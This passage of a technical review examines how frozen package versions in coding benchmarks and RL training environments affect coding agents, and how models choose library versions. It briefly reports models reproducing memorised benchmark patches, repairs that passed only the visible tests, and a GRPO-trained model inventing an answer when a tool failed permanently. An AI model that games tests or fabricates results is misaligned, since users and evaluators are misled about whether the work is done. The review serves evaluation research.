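A model could have gained that knowledge by reading about Django 4.1, without seeing the benchmark. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published tasks and strictly filtering training data by canary strings, unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and exclude them from training. Neither measure would remove the release notes for later versions from the training data, and users want models to know about those versions.

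OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, mostly because their tests are faulty or their descriptions are misleading or incomplete. By then, the pass rate of leading models on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

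### Lower scores on newer tasks

Researchers can also look for contamination by running the same model on old and new tasks. Zhang and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands agent, and Badertdinov and colleagues did it with several open models in a simple agent of their own.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.20% | 19.25% (SWE-bench-Live) |
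| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.3% (SWE-rebench) |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 35.2% | 21.9% (SWE-rebench) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% (SWE-rebench) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% (SWE-rebench) |

The first row is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because SWE-bench-Live wasn't entirely new to that model. Its issues date from January 2024 to April 2025, and the model version dates from 19 February 2025, so most of the issues are older than the model. If the model had memorised individual fixes, it should have done better on the older issues, but its success rate stayed roughly level from quarter to quarter. The model could still have had an advantage on Verified, which had been a public benchmark for months and which developers had used to tune their agents.

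Differences in repositories seem to explain little of the gap. The agent solved 22.96% of the 216 Live tasks from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, compared with 18.89% of the rest. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to familiar repositories, though a four-point difference could be chance with so few tasks. Even in the familiar repositories, the agent scored 20 points lower than on Verified. However, the mix of projects still differs. Django supplies 850 of the 2,294 problems in the full SWE-bench, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), but none of the problems in Live.

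Harder tasks are a more serious rival explanation. The agent solved 48% of the Live tasks whose reference patch changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose patch touched three or more files or more than 100 lines. The average Live patch touches 3.3 files and about 103 lines. Experts had also removed unclear problems from Verified, while an automatic process selected the tasks for Live. Measuring how much memorisation contributes would require comparing patches of similar size and quality from both sets.

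The SWE-rebench results have the same weakness, and Badertdinov and colleagues say that automatic selection may lower the scores. The two DeepSeek versions are more informative because both were tested on both sets of tasks. The March version scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. Harder tasks or different repositories would lower both versions' scores, but they don't easily explain why the improvement disappeared. Memorised solutions or training that targeted problems like those in Verified could explain it. But this is a single pair of models, and noise could hide a gain of two or three points on the new tasks.

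More recent results suggest that memorisation explains only part of the models' scores. On the February 2026 tasks, as the leaderboard stood in April, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3% and GPT-5.2 followed with 64.4%. That version of GPT-5.2 dates from 11 December 2025, so it could not have seen fixes made in February. OpenAI had found a GPT-5.2 model reproducing patches from Verified from memory, but GPT-5.2 also fixed most of the bugs in the February set.

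The best score in spring 2025 was 26.7%, but the increase since then isn't all due to better models. In February 2026, SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per task and, for some tasks, began giving the agent the names of functions that the tests call. The second change addresses the fault in the get_annotation task.

### New tasks with frozen versions

An agent could do well on all these new tasks and still depend on frozen versions, meaning that it has learned habits that work only while the packages stay the same. This differs from contamination, in which the model has seen the answer, because an agent can develop these habits on tasks whose answers it has never seen.

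An agent that has learned not to check which pandas version is installed can often pass a new task without checking anything, as it did in training, because the new task also has a single frozen set of packages. Pigott's tasks, for example, have no published solutions, but each one still starts from a pinned commit in a fixed image.

New tasks often use newer packages, so a model with outdated knowledge may lose points on them. The projects, bugs and tests are also new, so we can't tell from the overall score which of these changes caused a drop.

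To detect whether an agent depends on frozen versions, evaluators have to give it the same task with different versions. Xiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with repository states instead of packages. They moved the same requested change to an earlier state of the repository, where the correct prediction was different. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 63.3% of cases in the original state, 54.3% in the earlier state, and only 48.7% in both. In 12.8% of the pairs with two valid answers, it gave the same answer both times although the correct one had changed, which tests on the original states alone would not have shown.

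A test that changes package versions should also use new tasks. A model that has memorized a patch written for pandas 1.3.5 may repeat it under 2.3.1, where it no longer works. Evaluators could then mistake the memorized answer for a habit learned in frozen environments.

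## What an agent may wrongly learn from fixed versions

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that affects the reward. When the packages never change during a task, an agent's ability to cope with a change doesn't affect the reward.

### What the reward cannot tell apart

Let x be a task, v a package state (the exact version of everything installed), and R(τ, x, v) the reward that rollout τ earns on that task in that state. A frozen collection gives each task a single state, v(x). Training therefore tries to raise

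J_train = the average, over tasks x, of R(τ, x, v(x)),

whereas a person who uses the agent later cares about

J_use = the average, over tasks x and the package states v then in use, of R(τ, x, v).

Only the second expression includes rewards for states other than v(x). Two agents could behave identically in every training container but differently when the GWAS validator runs under pandas 2.3.1, where one reads the error and replaces append while the other gives up. Both have the same J_train, so training does not favour the better one.

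GRPO also fails to penalize patches that work only with the installed package versions, because all the rollouts it compares use those versions. Under pandas 1.3.5, a patch that calls append gets the same score as one that calls concat. Running more rollouts doesn't help, because none of them runs the patch under pandas 2.

Training on frozen versions doesn't directly teach an agent to cope with change, though skills it learned for other reasons may still help it do so. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, describe the common concern that agents trained in a single fixed environment tend to memorise it. Their example is a fire engine crossing a small grid. A coding agent trains in thousands of different containers, so the concern applies to it less directly.

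### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agent solves 60% of its tasks. It can check which package versions are installed before writing any code, but this lowers its reward by 0.02 because the training system penalizes length. If the versions have changed, the agent still solves 60% of its tasks when it checks, but only 30% when it doesn't.

In frozen training the versions never change, so an agent that checks earns 0.58 on average and one that skips earns 0.60. If a share p of real tasks involves a change, skipping earns 0.6 − 0.3p and checking still earns 0.58. The two are equal when

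p = 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7%.

| Share of tasks with changed versions | Checks first | Skips the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (frozen training) | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.585 |
| 6.7% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 33% | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Training would thus discourage a habit that is worthwhile once about one task in fifteen involves a change. TimeMachine-bench had a far higher failure rate, at more than a third, but it removed the projects' version limits, so everyday work probably involves fewer failures.

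The threshold doubles to about 13% if checking recovers only half of the lost success. If checking has no penalty, training on frozen versions neither encourages nor discourages it, so an agent that already checks may well continue.

The usual GRPO formula can magnify a reward difference as small as 0.02. Suppose all eight rollouts of a task pass, but the four that checked the versions receive 0.98 and the other four receive 1.00. Subtracting the mean of 0.99 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 gives the four that checked a score of −1 and the others +1, so the update penalizes the checks about as heavily as a failed test. Some researchers leave out the division by the standard deviation, including Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* and Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) in *Training the Whole Agent, Not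 Just the Model*. The scores would then be only −0.01 and +0.01.

A real habit faded in a similar way in one of the training runs that Tang and colleagues describe. Under plain GRPO, the agent ran tests 2.87 times per attempt early in its first pass through the training tasks, but only 1.58 times early in the second. The reward was pass or fail, with no penalty for length, but the average attempt used 52 of its 60 permitted turns, so running tests used up scarce turns. The agent may also have needed fewer tests on tasks it had seen before. Tang and colleagues don't establish the cause. In another training run, the agent had a testing tool and reminders to check its work, but test runs per attempt still fell from 2.83 to 1.21.

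### Old interfaces, prepared machines and missing practice

"Overfitting to frozen versions" could mean at least three things. The agent may memorise how old versions work, it may assume that someone has prepared the machine, or it may lack practice with upgrades.

An agent learns most of what it knows about old interfaces in pretraining, but reinforcement learning can strengthen that knowledge whenever a successful patch uses an old call. A few projects can also supply a large share of the training tasks. Of the 1,058 tasks that Tang and colleagues used, 399 come from the pandas repository and 163 from numpy. Their plain GRPO agent attempted each task eight times in each of two passes, so it made 6,384 attempts inside old copies of pandas. They didn't test whether the agent wrote older pandas code afterwards.

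Reinforcement learning can also make a model rely less on old knowledge. *ReCode* (2025) describes training models on about 2,000 examples of moving code to another library version, using information about what changed. The models then did better on interface changes that were not in the training set. This is the closest work to training with varied versions, but the model writes a single answer rather than working as an agent in a container, and its reward depends on how closely the text resembles a reference answer.

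An agent may also learn that its machine always comes prepared, with the packages installed and the tests able to run, and that it should leave the manifest alone. Builders work hard to prepare the machine. In *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, an agent installs the required packages before training begins. Some prompts even state that the machine is ready, such as the SWE-bench prompt in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), which states that all dependencies are already installed and that the agent needn't install any others. The researchers used this prompt for evaluation, but an agent that trained on such tasks would also find the dependencies installed every time.

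Grading can even penalise an upgrade, so that training discourages it. Tang and colleagues grade a submitted patch by applying it in a fresh copy of the task's container. Suppose an agent installs pandas 2.3.1 during its attempt and rewrites the validator to use a feature that only the new release has. Its own tests pass, but the fresh container still has pandas 1.3.5, so the held-out tests fail and the reward is zero. Changing the version in the manifest wouldn't help unless the test script reinstalled the packages.

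*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a much simpler setting. BabyAI, a simulated grid world, lists the available actions at every step. An agent trained there gradually came to depend on the list, and its long-range reasoning got worse.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a machine with all dependencies already installed. The harness prompt in *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) tells the agent to install missing dependencies from files such as requirements.txt, and *PIPer* (2025) makes environment setup the training task.

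Even an agent that expects versions to change may never have upgraded a package, read release notes or checked a registry for the latest version. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in a container with no network. An agent trained this way might later write a stale pin, one that excludes the latest release. *YUL* (2026) gives an example in which numpy is pinned to 1.26.4 when the latest release is 2.5.4.

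An agent can still practise upgrades when packages are pinned. After reinforcement learning, 14% of the tool calls by Zhu and colleagues' agent went to its upgrade tool, and 71% went to the tool that builds and validates the project. The agent practised upgrades because most of its tasks were dependency failures. It would rarely have had a reason to do so in an ordinary collection of bug-fixing tasks.

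The remedies differ too. Current documentation should help an agent that remembers an old interface, and a sentence in the prompt may be enough for one that wrongly assumes the machine is ready. An agent that lacks practice with upgrades probably needs training tasks that reward them.

### Tasks frozen at many different dates

There is good reason to doubt that frozen training teaches agents to ignore versions. The tasks in a collection such as SWE-rebench V2 span more than a decade, and pandas behaves differently in 0.25, 1.3.5 and 2.x. An agent that relies on memory without checking the installed version will therefore often be wrong during training too.

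When the model's memory of a package is wrong, GRPO can reward checking the installed version even if that version never changes. Suppose the model tends to write `append`, but the task's container holds pandas 2.x, which removed that method. Eight rollouts all have the same packages installed. Those that look up the version use `concat` and pass, while those that trust memory fail, so GRPO's comparison between them favours looking up the version.

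The same break-even calculation applies here, with the same invented figures. If q is the share of training tasks in which the model's first guess about a package is wrong, checking is worthwhile during training with frozen versions once q exceeds 6.7%. If the tasks span a decade, q could easily be higher, although it would fall if the model learned to guess the date from clues in the repository.

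The agent may not need to check which version is installed, because it can run the code, read the error that a DataFrame has no attribute `append`, and correct the call. Frozen tasks give plenty of practice at this, and the same method works just as well on a project that a later release has broken.

I find this convincing against the simple worry that agents learn versions don't matter. But frozen tasks also let an agent succeed by imitating the surrounding code, whatever the repository's date. Builders keep a task only if the reference patch passes its tests, so the repository's existing code nearly always works with the installed packages. Neighbouring functions call append in a repository from 2021 and concat in one from 2024, and both calls work where they appear, so an agent that copies them rarely needs to know the version.

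The shortcut fails on the validator under pandas 2.3.1 because the surrounding code no longer works with that version. Adding more dates to the training set doesn't expose the problem, because the code and packages match at every date. Exposing it would require tasks whose code is incompatible with the installed packages, and validation tends to remove such tasks unless the reference patch happens to fix the mismatch. It is unknown how much agents rely on this shortcut.

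Varying the dates also helps less with the other two problems. Containers from 2015 and 2025 both come with their packages already installed, and an agent can't practice using a registry in a container without a network, whatever the container's date.

### When familiar tools change

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with a fixed set of tools for looking up places and doing calculations. They trained one with GRPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct examples. They then changed the tools. Although these tools are not software packages, they too have names and documented behaviour that can change.

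The GRPO model handled changes well when it was told about them. It switched tools when a message said that one was obsolete and named another. When a tool's documented multiplier changed from 0.5 to 0.1, it followed the new rule better than the fine-tuned model did. A removed pandas method is a similar case, since the call raises an error that identifies the missing method.

Both models did worse when a tool returned nothing and gave no explanation, and the problem grew as training went on. This kind of failure is closer to a package that silently changes its results. Both models also failed badly when the researchers reversed the order in which the tools had to run, even though the documentation gave the new order. The models often kept using the order from training.

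In another test, a necessary tool failed permanently and no alternative existed. The GRPO model usually recognised the failure but made up an answer anyway. Lv and colleagues think this is because every training problem had a solution. Frozen coding tasks also all have solutions, so an agent trained on them could expect to find one even in a project that it can't repair without a newer package.

The fine-tuned model provides the clearest sign that training on fixed tools can make a model more brittle. A message redirecting the model to a new tool lowered its accuracy by 8.5 points before fine-tuning and by 45.3 points after 800 training steps. Part of the larger drop may be because the model had less accuracy to lose before fine-tuning. The GRPO model didn't show the same weakness under redirection, so the result shouldn't be applied directly to agents trained with reinforcement learning.

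### One kind of puzzle or four

If fixed conditions make agents brittle, varying them during training might help. *Domain randomisation*, a method from robotics, does this with conditions such as friction and sensor noise, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to agents that use tools.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested a different kind of variety while keeping the number of problems fixed. They gave one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model 20,000 problems of a single type, writing a program from examples of inputs and outputs. They gave another copy 5,000 problems of that type and 5,000 of each of three others: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail.

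The mixed training gave better results on mathematics problems, which neither copy had trained on. On programming problems, the mixed copy solved slightly fewer at the first attempt but more within ten attempts. It also avoided overfitting to easy problems at the expense of medium ones, as happened with the single-kind training. Adding more problems of the same kind, going from 25,000 to 81,000 real programming-contest problems, had barely raised the scores.

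This makes it plausible that a builder with a limited budget should spend some of it on variety. But the four kinds of problem exercise different skills, whereas fixing the same bug under pandas 1.3.5 and 2.3.1 exercises mostly the same ones. The puzzles also have no manifest or packages to upgrade. The slightly lower first-attempt score is also a concern, because users usually want the first patch to work.

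Variety may also slow learning. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), random tool failures during training made a small model learn more slowly and less steadily, but its final success rate changed only slightly. The final test contained no such failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent became better at handling them.

### Taking away the tools an agent trained with

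Tang and colleagues ran an experiment that looks much more like a test for dependence on a fixed environment. In their method, HarnessAdapt-RL, a second model studies the agent's attempts during training and adds or revises tools, such as one that edits files safely and one that runs related tests before submission. The 9-billion-parameter agent keeps learning as its harness changes. After training, the researchers removed the new tools and reminders without changing the agent.

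| Agent and benchmark | Basic harness | With the new tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the tools, SWE-bench Verified | 52.8% | 57.6% | 4.8 points |
| Trained with the tools, SWE-bench Multilingual | 29.6% | 37.3% | 7.7 points |
| Trained with the tools, SWE-Bench Pro | 35.0% | 39.7% | 4.7 points |
| Trained without them, SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 54.2% | 2.0 points |
| Trained without them, SWE-bench Multilingual | 28.0% | 33.3% | 5.3 points |
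| Trained without them, SWE-Bench Pro | 34.6% | 36.9% | 2.3 points |

Most of the loss of up to 7.7 points occurs because the tools are useful, even to an agent that has never seen them before. Results from the comparison agent, which trained without the tools, suggest that the loss doesn't reflect strong dependence on the training environment. In the basic harness, the agent that trained with the tools did about as well as the comparison agent. It was 0.7 points ahead over all three benchmarks (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +2.3), so training with the tools did no visible harm to its ability to work without them.

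Familiarity with the tools mattered somewhat, since they added 2.5 points more for the agent that had trained with them (interval 1.0 to 4.2). Each agent was trained only once, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

A test with changed packages also needs a comparison with a similar agent trained without frozen versions. If an agent scores eight points lower under new versions, the new versions may just make the tasks harder. Without the comparison, researchers cannot tell how much of the loss is due to the frozen training.

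In a more worrying part of the same study, the researchers gave some agents hints during training that named the file, the function and the exact edit to make. These agents succeeded more often in training, but without the hints they averaged 32.7%, compared with 35.3% for plain GRPO. Agents whose hints explained only the general idea of the repair reached 38.3%. The concrete hints showed agents where the fault was, so they got less practice at finding it themselves. A prepared container likewise spares agents from installing packages, so it may be closer to the concrete hints than to the extra tools. This is only an analogy, since none of these agents had to install anything in the tests.

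### Repair skills that carry over

Training gains sometimes do not carry over after even a modest change of set-up. Zhu and colleagues trained their agent in a simplified version of LinkedIn's repair system, where its success rate on test problems rose from 17% to 24%. In the full system, it did only marginally better than the untrained model. The simplified version allowed 30 steps instead of 50, attempted each repair once and left out a model that judged the changes. The two systems did not differ in package versions, so the result shows only that an agent's habits can be specific to the set-up it trained in.

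The choice of harness can affect a coding agent's score more than reinforcement learning does. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning across four harnesses added only 0.48 or 0.77 points to a fine-tuned model's score, depending on the reward scaling. The interval for the larger gain includes zero, and scores varied much more between harnesses. A comparison between package versions should therefore use a single harness.

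Some repair skill does seem to transfer. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write repairs without an agent harness. The prompt supplied the relevant code, so the model didn't have to explore a repository or use tools. Its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in Agentless Mini, which works in much the same way, and from 49.8% to 50.8% in OpenHands, where the model has to act as an agent. The one-point gain in OpenHands is about five more of the 500 tasks solved per run, which could be partly chance.

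Most of these training tasks had no runnable container, so another language model judged the repairs. The gain in OpenHands therefore can't have come from habits that the model learned in a frozen environment during this stage. But training without packages doesn't remove the problem of old versions, because the judge's knowledge of packages can also be out of date. If it learned pandas from code written before 2023, it could approve a call to `append` that fails in pandas 2.

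## Testing whether a model can write code for a given library version

The simplest way to find out whether a model can write code for pandas 2 is to state the version, ask for a short piece of code and run the answer with that version installed. An answer that calls `DataFrame.append`, for example, fails because pandas 2 removed that method.

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026) wrote 328 problems of this kind for *GitChameleon 2.0*, covering 26 Python libraries. They searched change logs for breaking changes and built a problem around each one, which took more than 350 hours. They state the version in the prompt and run the tests with exactly that version installed. They deliberately chose versions from 2014 to 2023, which most of the models had probably seen in training, so the difficulty is in keeping several remembered versions apart.

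Earlier benchmarks mostly compared text instead of running code. *VersiCode* (2024) relied largely on matching strings, and *LibEvolutionEval* (2024) had models fill a gap in existing code and measured how closely the result resembled the original. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025) counted calls to deprecated functions in eight Python libraries and found them in 25% to 38% of cases, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Text matching can reject a correct answer that uses a different function, and it doesn't show whether the code works.

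### One problem in full

In one GitChameleon problem, a model must write a function called log_ndtr using version 1.9.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch did not have a function for this calculation until version 1.11.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Environment | Python 3.7, PyTorch 1.9.0, SciPy 1.7.3, NumPy 1.21.6 |
| Task | Compute the logarithm of the standard normal distribution's cumulative distribution function (CDF), using another library if PyTorch has nothing suitable |
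| Starting code | An import of PyTorch and an empty function, `log_ndtr(input_tensor)` |
| Visible test | Run the function on 20 evenly spaced numbers from −10 to 10 and compare the results with stored values, which start at −53.231 and end near zero |
| Held-out tests | A larger set of unit tests, which alone decide the score |
| Reference solution | `torch.from_numpy(norm.logcdf(input_tensor.numpy()))`, with `norm` taken from SciPy |

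Misra and colleagues had Zencoder, a commercial coding agent, write and run the held-out tests. They fixed the remaining errors with further model calls and some manual work. One test for a similar problem, about a Bessel function, compares the answer with SciPy's at 10, −10, 20 and −20.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both failed the log_ndtr problem. Gemini called a `log_cdf` method that PyTorch's normal distribution doesn't have, apparently confusing PyTorch with another library. Claude took the logarithm of PyTorch's ordinary CDF. That code runs in 1.9.0, but for an input of −10 the CDF is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the logarithm becomes minus infinity instead of −53.231.

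Neither model called the function added in 1.11. Misra and colleagues present this problem as a trap for models that ignore the stated version, but Claude made a numerical mistake and Gemini was wrong about which library has the method. The researchers acknowledge that they don't separate logic errors from version errors, though they kept the logic simple. So a model that scores 50% did not necessarily get the version wrong on every problem it failed.

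Other failures do come from mistakes about the version. On a related problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in a comment that PyTorch 1.9.0 includes torch.special.i1. It doesn't, so the answer raised an error on every test.

### Error messages help more than documentation

In the simplest setting, the model answers once without tools. Several large commercial models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 48% and 51%. The newest models that Misra and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 55.2% and 43.6%. Both came out in December 2025, and later models may well do better. Each score has a standard error of almost three points, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable. The release year of the requested version did not significantly affect scores in most settings.

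Misra and colleagues also gave the models two kinds of help. In self-debugging, a model that fails receives the error from the visible test and tries again. In retrieval, a search system adds three passages of library documentation to the prompt.

| Model | One answer | Self-debugging | Retrieved documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 67.7% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 65.9% | 55.2% |
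| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

After seeing an error message, the smallest model does at least as well as the largest ones. This supports the idea that an agent can make up for poor memory of a package by running its code and reading the errors. But some of these messages are unusually helpful. In a problem about the charting library seaborn, the test's error message includes an instruction not to use the `bw` argument and the names of the two arguments that replace it. Self-debugging also raised scores more on the visible tests than on the held-out ones, so some repairs worked only for the visible tests.

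The scores with documentation probably understate how much the right page would help. The search system found only about half of the relevant passages, so the model was often working from the wrong pages. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with retrieval, 59.4%.

Agents with web search did better when they could also run code in eight of the nine combinations of model and search tool. A sandbox containing the right packages raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 41.7% to 55.3% with one search tool, and GPT-4o's from 25.4% to 50.0% with another. Without the sandbox, GPT-4o did far worse as a search agent than when it answered directly (49.1%). In a different harness, Mini-SWE Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% and GPT-5 Mini 36.3%.

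None of these agents reached the self-debugging scores in the table. Much of the difference may be because self-debugging supplied the result of a real test, while the sandbox only ran the agent's own program.

Zencoder's attempt at the Bessel problem shows how web search can fail. The agent searched the web three times to find out whether PyTorch 1.10 had the function it needed. It found no clear answer and wrote its own approximation, which was off by about 0.6% at an input of 20 and failed the test. PyTorch 1.10 does have the function, and inspecting an installed copy would have shown this.

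### When documentation contradicts memory

GitChameleon mostly tests versions that the models had probably seen. Ashik and colleagues wanted to test versions that the models had not seen, so they collected 270 changes that Python libraries made after December 2023 and tested 11 models trained before then. The libraries deprecated or removed 45 functions, modified 128 and added 97.

Each model had to write a short example using the updated interface, meaning the function names and arguments that programmers rely on. The model received a brief description of the change, either alone or with the full documentation. GPT-5 mini then classified whether each answer contained an attempt to use the update, and its classifications matched human judgements on 91.4% of 1,000 examples. The researchers ran the answers that contained an attempt, using the library version that introduced the change.

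| Measure | Description only | Description and documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that tried to use the update | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Of those, answers that ran without error | 42.55% | 66.36% |

Together, the two measures imply that when the model had only the description, roughly a third of its answers both used the update and ran. With the documentation, about 60% did. Asking the model to reason first and then check its own work raised the second measure further, to about 74%.

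Documentation therefore usually overrides a model's memory, at least in its choice of function. With all this help, 195 of 2,970 answers (6.6%) still did not use the update. GPT-5 mini classified 56 of them, about 2% of all answers, as using the old interface, either alone or mixed with the new one. Memory may have influenced some of the others too. For example, when asked to demonstrate the new function numpy.unique_values, GPT-4o mini called the older numpy.unique.

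Using the new function correctly was harder. Another 781 answers tried to use the update but didn't run. Nearly half of these failed for unrelated reasons such as syntax errors, and 26.6% passed the wrong arguments, some of which the models may have remembered from earlier versions. Modified functions caused the most trouble, probably because the models recognized the name and used the arguments they already knew. In one odd case, CodeLlama-13B did worse on modified functions when given documentation, and the share of its answers that ran fell from 41.9% to 14.3%.

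These numbers come from old and mostly small models, because the design required models trained before December 2023. The open models have at most 34 billion parameters, and the only commercial one is GPT-4o mini. The study would not have detected code that runs without an error but gives the wrong result.

### Old patterns in Rust

A model may know about a newer interface and still write code the old way. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this in Rust, which has a new release about every six weeks. It turns 588 interface changes into programming tasks whose descriptions don't name the function to use.

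In their main example, the task is to get a reference to the first few elements of a list. Rust 1.77.0 introduced a safe method for this, `first_chunk_mut`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead checked the length by hand and used an "unsafe" pointer conversion, which bypasses some of Rust's memory checks. When the researchers told it about the change, it used the new method.

The example is weak evidence because the method became standard in March 2024 and the model's knowledge ends in April 2024, so the model can have seen very little code that used it. A comparison across five models provides better evidence. It used 204 tasks based on changes from July to October 2023, which fall within the training period of all five. The models solved 56.1% of these tasks from the description alone and 70.9% when they also received information about the interface. Without that information, they evidently failed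 to use some interfaces that they could have learned in training.

A preference for older patterns would explain this gain, but some of it could come from models that chose the new interface and got a detail wrong. The test programs also check that the answer contains the intended call, so a model can fail by writing Rust that works, such as Claude's pointer conversion.

On 220 tasks based on changes made after all five models' training data ended, the success rate was 32.5% without interface information and 41.4% with it. Missing knowledge does not explain the whole drop from 56.1% to 32.5%, because the models still did much worse on the later tasks when they had the information. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of documentation for interfaces they already know, but the later tasks may also be more difficult.

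The type of change matters too, though the Rust and Python results seem to conflict. In Rust, the models did best on newly stabilised functions (65.8%) and worst on functions whose behaviour had changed (38.0%). In GitChameleon, which tests Python, behaviour changes were the easiest and new features the hardest. This is probably because Liang and colleagues supplied the interface information for the Rust comparison, and a description of a new function contains almost everything the model needs. In GitChameleon's plain setting, the model has to rely on its training to determine whether the function existed yet.

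### What reinforcement learning might have changed

All these tests mainly measure knowledge, most of it from pretraining, so a low score is not evidence that reinforcement learning in frozen environments did harm. Like TimeMachine-bench, GitChameleon states the version in its prompts, and in most settings it gives the model no live environment for inspecting or upgrading a package.

Testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning would be more informative. The plain GRPO agent that Tang and colleagues trained would be a good one to test, because so much of its training took place in old copies of pandas. If that training strengthened its memory of old interfaces, it should do worse than the original model on problems about later pandas versions, but no worse on the versions it trained with. A drop on every version would suggest general forgetting instead. The test would need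 many more pandas problems than GitChameleon has, since even its full set of 328 problems can easily miss a change of two or three points.

The closest comparison in GitChameleon 2.0 is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Both started from the same base model, and R1 was trained with extensive reinforcement learning. With retrieved documentation, R1 scored 51.2% and V3 48.9%, well within the margin of error. The comparison isn't a clean before-and-after test, because V3 also had some reinforcement learning, and R1's training focused on reasoning problems rather than repositories in frozen containers. Reinforcement learning can improve version-specific knowledge, as *ReCode*'s training on interface updates did.

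A small change to the procedure would test whether an agent habitually checks the package version, in addition to testing its knowledge. The evaluator would leave the version out of the prompt, put the agent in a container with the package installed, and compare how often the agent looks up the version before and after reinforcement learning.

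## Testing which package versions agents choose

GitChameleon and similar tests state the library version in the prompt, but users usually don't in everyday work. When a user asks for a script that analyses a table, for example, the model chooses whether to use pandas and which release to declare.

### Versions written from memory

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten language models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and recorded the Python package versions they chose. The models answered once, without tools, so they could rely only on what they had learned in training. The prompt had two forms, one requiring a comment with the version beside every import and the other requiring a requirements.txt file along with the code.

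Whether a model gave a version depended more on the form of the prompt than on the model. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95.18% of packages in comments but only 6.45% in requirements files. Across the ten models, the rates ranged from 26.83% to 95.18% in comments and from 6.45% to 59.19% in requirements files. When a model names a package without a version, the resolver can still pick a current release.

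When the models did specify versions, they mostly used the same few. For requests, a package for fetching web pages, 75% of the versions they gave were 2.31.0. About 11% of all the versions in comments matched no published release. For example, several models specified version 4.8.0 of opencv-python, but that package's releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74.

The versions were also old. For each model, Wang and colleagues measured the lag between the median release date of its chosen versions and its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The lag ranged from 9 months for Kimi K2.5 to 31 months for Qwen3.5-397B. Both figures are uncertain because the developers of these two models publish no cutoff, so the researchers had to ask the models. The median release dates are more reliable. They were July 2023 for Kimi and June 2023 for Qwen, more than two years before both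 models came out in early 2026.

The researchers say the lag arises because a release from 2023 appears in far more manifests and tutorials than one that came out just before the cutoff. If so, the problem comes from pretraining, and newer training data won't quickly fix it. Qwen3.5-397B has the most recent cutoff of the ten models and the longest lag.

Old package versions often don't install on a current machine. Python 3.12 removed distutils, a module that many older packages need during installation. On a second set of tasks, the packages installed and the function calls passed an automatic check for 90.77% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers under Python 3.10, but for 34.19% under Python 3.12.

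### Vulnerable versions, and who chose them

With version comments, between 36.70% and 55.70% of tasks, depending on the model, involved at least one package version with a known vulnerability (a security flaw listed in a public catalogue). This overstates how often the models chose badly, because the researchers used only packages with at least one vulnerability on record. Also, wherever a model gave no version, they filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted any vulnerabilities in it.

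Django 6.0.1 is the most common vulnerable choice on their list, appearing 400 times across all ten models. But Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the cutoffs of nine of the ten, so almost all of those appearances must come from filling in versions the models left open. GPT-5.4's requirements files give an idea of the size of this effect. They left nearly every version open, and 28.10% of the tasks still involved a vulnerable release, compared with 46.20% when the model wrote versions in comments. So roughly 18 of those 46 percentage points come from the versions GPT-5.4 picked.

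Wang and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In the second, they looked up a version of each package and put it in the prompt, choosing the newest release with no known vulnerabilities or, if there was none, the release with the fewest.

| Model | Tasks with a vulnerable version | After an instruction to avoid them | With versions supplied |
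|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.2% | 44.0% | 10.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.5% | 54.8% | 15.0% |
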